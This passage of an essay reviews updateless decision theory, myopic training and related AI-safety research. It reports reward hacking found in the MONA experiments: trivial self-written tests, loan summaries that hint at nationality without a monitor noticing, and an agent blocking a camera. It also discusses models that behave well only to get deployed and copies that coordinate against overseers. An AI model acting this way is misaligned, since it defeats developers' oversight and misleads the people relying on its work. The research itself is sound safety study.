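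Several commenters looked for a better way to set the timing. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very start and decide at once how to respond. Demski answered that the agent couldn't recognise them that early, because the market's first beliefs would be too poor. Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage in which an even earlier state of the market determines how the early one is used. Martín Soto replied that the same problem would recur at the earliest stage, which has the least information. He thought no general solution was possible, because a designer would already have to know which information the agent should respond to. Knowing that would require either long thought, which is itself a form of updating, or a lucky choice of prior.

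Soto's argument also applies to infra-Bayesian agents. Their update keeps later choices in line with the original hypotheses, so any weight on a far-fetched branch in those hypotheses stays in the offset. The remaining option is to judge priors case by case, and Demski suggests respecting human intuitions about what an agent should be updateless about. Most people who would pay Omega over a coin toss would probably not pay over whether 2 + 2 is 4. Intuitions are much less clear for a calculation of medium difficulty.

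### Agents that model themselves

Another approach treats the agent as part of the world it is trying to predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose hypotheses are whole *universes*, which generate its own actions as well as its observations. The agent therefore updates its beliefs when it acts, as well as when it sees the result. For example, choosing to cooperate is evidence that it lives in a universe where agents like it cooperate.

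Take the prisoner's dilemma from the LOLA experiments, with −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 for a lone defector against −3 for the other player. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the other player will cooperate or defect, but gives a probability of 90 per cent to their making the same choice. If it takes its own action as evidence, cooperating is worth −1.2 and defecting −1.8. If it learns only from observations, the other player's chance of cooperating stays at one half, so cooperating is worth −2 and defecting −1. (The probabilities are invented.)

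An agent can have a self-model without being updateless. Meulemans and colleagues call their approach a form of evidential decision theory that conditions on single actions. They chose it because it allows new ways to cooperate and because it resembles current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities for both actions and observations. In functional decision theory, an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. Meulemans and colleagues argue that their approach captures some of the benefits of that theory without having to define what would happen if a fixed program behaved differently.

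This holds for an agent facing its twin, but not for every problem with a predictor. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees tails assigns probability only to universes in which the coin came up tails. Paying is then worth −100, so the agent refuses unless it thinks it might itself be Omega's simulation. It would also pay the blackmailer in the XOR problem. Both conclusions are inferences from how the agent updates. Conditioning on the agent's whole future policy would not help in counterfactual mugging, because the agent would still start from a history that contains tails. Meulemans and colleagues set aside conditioning on whole policies as hard to formalise in their setting.

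The main results of Meulemans and colleagues concern agents that learn alongside other learners. If an agent's prior gives some probability to the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth, even while other agents change. In repeated interaction, such agents approach a state in which each responds as well as possible to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are. Meulemans and colleagues also construct a class of universes broad enough to contain these agents, which had long been difficult to do. However, the construction is not computable and requires all the agents to consult the same idealised source of predictions.

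The prior matters just as much here, because it can stop an agent from exploring. An agent may believe that trying something new would show that it lives in a universe with terrible rewards. It then never tries, so it never finds out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any environment, some prior of this kind makes that policy look best. Random exploration can correct such a belief, but it may also lead the agent into irreversible harm. An updateless agent can have the same problem if its prior gives enough weight to disaster, because it would also choose a policy that never tests the belief.

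## Should a learner be trained this way?

An agent that sticks to its prior keeps the mistakes in it, so a developer needs a good reason to train one. The usual reasons are stability, better results against predictors, cooperation between copies and resistance to threats, but each depends on an assumption that may not hold.

### The case for counting every route

*Open Problems with Myopia* points out that a causal agent gets less utility than an updateless one in many problems, so a causal agent that understands its own situation will modify itself to accept deals it used to refuse. The deployed agent would then behave differently from the one its developers tested. An updateless agent has no such reason to change, but this stability also means that errors in its prior will persist, because it will see nothing in its own behaviour to fix.

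The second argument is that an updateless agent earns more when others can predict it, such as 10 instead of 5 in Newcomb's problem. This requires somebody to read the policy and respond to it. It also requires a reward that measures what the developer wants, which is harder to arrange. Suppose users rate an assistant, and its policy is to be unhelpful to anyone who has rated it badly. Each unhelpful answer costs it a good rating, but once users know about the policy, they all rate it more generously. A learner that credits only its own answers gains nothing from this reputation, while an updateless one counts it in full. The more routes to reward an objective counts, the more of them will be routes that nobody intended. (The example is invented.)

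Copies of one model can also do better by choosing a policy together. In the prisoner's dilemma from the LOLA experiments, that policy is to always cooperate. This assumes that the copies choose alike, and even then a developer can get the same result more simply by giving each copy the sum of both rewards. Cooperating then adds 1 to the total whatever the other copy does, so ordinary reinforcement learning will teach it. An updateless objective makes a difference mainly where the developer has not rewarded the copies as a team. Sometimes the developer has a good reason not to do so. If one copy's job is to check the other's work, for example, cooperation between them could mean letting errors through.

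The argument about threats is similar to the one for carrying out Alice's threat against Bob, seen from the other side. Suppose a blackmailer demands 10, threatens 100 of damage, and approaches only agents whose policy is to pay. An agent that decides after receiving the threat compares 10 with 100 and pays, so it keeps receiving threats. An agent with a policy of refusing never hears from the blackmailer. However, some blackmailers may threaten everyone without checking, and then do the damage if refused. If they make up a share u of all blackmailers, refusing costs 100u on average and paying costs 10, so refusing is better only if u is below 10 per cent. A blackmailer can also adopt a policy of ignoring refusals, precisely to make refusing expensive. Two agents that have each fixed a policy of never giving way will both lose. (These figures are invented too.)

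### Routes a designer may want ignored

*Partial Agency* distinguishes *full agency*, in which an agent uses every available means of affecting what it cares about, from *partial agency*, in which it leaves some of them unused. An updateless agent is close to a full agent. Demski's examples of partial agency include an agent that changes its beliefs to fit the world but not the world to fit its beliefs, one that respects an off button, and one that does not manipulate people.

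Demski had mostly worked on removing barriers to full agency. He expected agents to become full agents in the long run and expected that attempts to engineer exceptions would fail. In this post he partly moved away from that view, because partial agency is sometimes what a designer wants and is very common in nature. It even seems necessary inside a full agent, which needs accurate beliefs to plan.

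One commenter disagreed, arguing that the difference between means and ends explains these cases better, because accurate beliefs are a means to other goals. He also expected that a model able to reason would work out what its objective really rewards and move toward full agency. In his view, any restriction training could impose would either handicap a powerful system too much or fail to work. Demski replied that he was claiming only that training can reward partial agency while the rules of the game stay intact. He accepted that a clever enough model might still change those rules.

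The methods that an assistant or a recommender should not use to earn reward often involve influencing its own future inputs. The simulated news recommenders that drove away unpredictable users became more accurate, but no publisher would want to gain accuracy that way.

### A forecast that makes itself true

Forecasting shows most clearly why a designer might want a learner to ignore a route. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 50 per cent, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 20 per cent. Otherwise, they panic and the chance is 98 per cent. The forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, where a run counts as 1 and no run counts as 0.

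| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 98% | 0.16 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.02 |

Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if an honest forecast has the best expected score whenever the forecast does not affect the event. The squared penalty is proper, so 20 per cent has the lowest expected penalty among the forecasts that keep depositors calm, and 98 per cent has the lowest among those that alarm them. But a forecaster that takes its effect on depositors into account will also compare these two forecasts. It will publish 98 per cent and cause a run, because a near-certain event is easier to predict.

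Scoring rules do not guarantee accuracy when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose depositors respond gradually, so that the chance of a run is 10 per cent plus 0.7 times the forecast. The only accurate forecast is then one third, which has an average penalty of 0.22 under the quadratic score. A forecast of zero has an average penalty of only 0.10, although the true chance of a run is then 10 per cent. The logarithmic score hardly helps, even though its penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. The forecast with the lowest average penalty under this score is about 4 per cent, when the true chance is about 13 per cent.

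A forecaster that ignores its effect on depositors behaves differently. It treats the chance of a run as given and moves its forecast toward that. In the gradual case it goes from 0 to 10 per cent, then 17, then 22, and approaches one third. In the first case it ends at 20 or 98 per cent, depending on which side of 50 it started. It therefore has no motive to cause a run, but could still cause one. The designer could instead score only forecasts that nobody reads, which would teach the forecaster about a world in which nobody reads forecasts. (All these figures are calculations for an invented example.)

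Evan Hubinger, whose work on myopia prompted Demski's posts, wanted a stricter restriction. He distinguished objectives about the state of the world, those about the agent's own experience, and those about its output alone. Only the last kind seemed safe to him, because an agent that never considers the effects of its output has no reason to steer anything. He accepted that such an agent might still make self-fulfilling forecasts, but he was not very concerned as long as it was not choosing among them to serve some hidden aim.

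Demski objected that any goal about the world can become a goal about outputs if each output is scored by its expected consequences. Hubinger agreed, and said he meant an objective that scores the output without evaluating its consequences. That is clear enough as a specification, but it is much harder to check whether a trained network has such an objective.

### Short-sighted training, long-sighted reasoning

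*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes *myopic training*, which rewards only immediate results, from *myopic cognition*, in which the agent cares only about immediate results. Myopic training may not produce myopic cognition. A network trained on immediate rewards could learn the goal of doing well in training, and behave perfectly until some other behaviour served that goal better.

An agent that cares only about the present can still act in ways that benefit other times. In one version of the post's button example, pressing the button earns 1 now but takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. If the agent does not know which step it is at, and thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is past step 1,000, it will not press the button. The concern in the post is that a model unsure whether it is in training or in use might, for the same reason, behave well just to get deployed.

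Another version resembles counterfactual mugging. One button ends the environment and earns a reward of 1. The other loses 1 but gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. If that earlier agent decides whether to let its successor exist by simulating the successor's choice, the successor may press the second button, even though an agent that already exists would seem to do best by taking the 1. A deployed model that reasoned this way might serve the goals of earlier versions of itself rather than those of its users.

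The post therefore suggests building agents with a "dumb" decision theory. They would defect against copies of themselves, take both boxes, refuse counterfactual muggings, never doubt who they are or what time it is, and never turn themselves or others into agents that reason differently. Causal decision theory meets most of these requirements but fails the last. One commenter doubted that anyone could train an agent to have such exact beliefs about its place in the world, and thought it might be as hard as giving it the right goals. Another thought that current policy-gradient training already pushes reward-seeking models toward most of the list, and that the difficult part is stopping them from changing themselves after long reflection.

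### A test of restricting what the learner optimises

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method that leaves out some routes to reward on purpose. Their concern is *reward hacking*, in which a learner earns high reward in a way its designers would not want, and especially hacks that take several steps. Under Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, the learner chooses each action to maximise

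r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Rewards that arrive later have no effect on how training judges the action. The learner can still follow long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both:

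- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA it earned less measured reward and wrote better code.
- A language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor did not notice. With MONA it scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.
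- An agent on a small grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this. The ordinary learner blocked the camera and pushed in a second box. The MONA learner did not.

The protection also fails easily. In the loan task, the hints returned when the overseer based its approval on how well a frozen decision-maker did when run on each summary. Approval has to rest on a judgement made in advance, because approval based on results lets later reward back in. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as code that detects the expected tests and prints the right answers.

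The drawback is that a MONA learner will not discover good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a mistake. They proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks they thought developers could still detect and correct.

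In the main grid-task experiment, MONA's overseer had perfect foresight. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this overseer with a trained model. In the data released with the original experiments, a neural network hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases under ordinary training. Under MONA it never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. With Heath's best trained overseer, the agent also never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. This agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have learned too little to hack the reward or to do the task.

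A MONA learner facing Newcomb's problem would take both boxes by default, since its immediate reward is always 5 higher that way. But an overseer who understands the predictor could add more than 5 in approval for taking one. The developer would then decide which responses to the policy should count, and the learner would have no reason to look for others. This offers some of the gains of an updateless objective without its appetite for every route, as long as the overseer can foresee the response. (This is an inference, not something MONA's experiments tested.)

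### What language models say they would do

Large language models are trained on a good deal of decision theory, and most now recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* cites a December 2024 finding by Oesterheld and colleagues that models that were better at decision theory and more capable in general gave one-boxing answers more often. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported an informal test in which every model chose one box. Some answers gave reasons typical of evidential decision theory, and none named functional decision theory.

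The later post, from early 2026, added the smoking lesion problem, in which a condition causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, but smoking is harmless. A simple evidential agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the condition. The models chose to smoke, which together with their one-boxing fits functional decision theory better than evidential decision theory. They also gave the thirder's answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem.

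DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about predictors and copies, provides more systematic measurements. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes 407 questions that test whether a model can reason about such situations, and another 130 about what it favours, which have no correct answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of the first group right, where guessing would give 40 per cent according to Epoch AI. A model can therefore know what each theory recommends without following any of them.

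None of this shows that models lean toward updateless choice, because evidential and updateless agents both take one box in the standard problem. Distinguishing them requires a question in which the agent learns the relevant fact before choosing. In the transparent version, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses to examine how agents should treat their observations, the agent can see that the second box is full. A member of the DTBench team has said they would like to add questions on updatelessness but have not made it a priority.

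### What training does to them

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment on how the behaviour and stated views of a model, Kimi K2.6, change together. Kimi played one-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. When it cooperated, it lost 1 point and its copy gained 2. In a sample from the start of training, Kimi reasoned that an identical copy would make the same choice, and cooperated.

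The experimenters used a version of GRPO that scored each of 16 responses to a prompt by its average result against the other 15. Defecting always scores higher, because every response faces nearly the same mixture of opponents. After 70 training steps Kimi had learned to defect, so its copies earned less than before. One would expect this result from Bell and colleagues' theorem and the GRPO calculation for Newcomb's problem.

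The training also changed Kimi's answers about decision theory. When asked to name the correct theory, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to choose causal decision theory. On the 130 DTBench questions about attitudes, 24 answers changed from favouring evidential decision theory to favouring causal decision theory, and 2 changed the other way.

It is less clear how much these answers reveal. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 after. It never answered yes, before or after training, when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem. One commenter suspected that models mostly give the answers people seem to want, since anyone who brings up functional decision theory is probably a fan of it. That could also explain why Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named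 functional decision theory as their favourite in all 100 samples. Neither result predicts how these models would act if their reward depended on their actions.

The experimenters chose prompts that closely matched the textbook problem and a scoring method that made the effect easy to observe. They expect the pressure toward causal reasoning to be weaker and noisier in commercial training, and think developers might easily override it. Developers who train groups of agents probably reward each group as a whole, which favours cooperation.

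Some readers thought that a training method must be broken if it lowers average reward. One commenter replied that standard reinforcement learning is supposed to lower it when a model plays against itself, and that no one has yet formalised an alternative. The commenter added that current models may be safer this way, because copies that do not coordinate with one another are also less able to coordinate against the people overseeing them.
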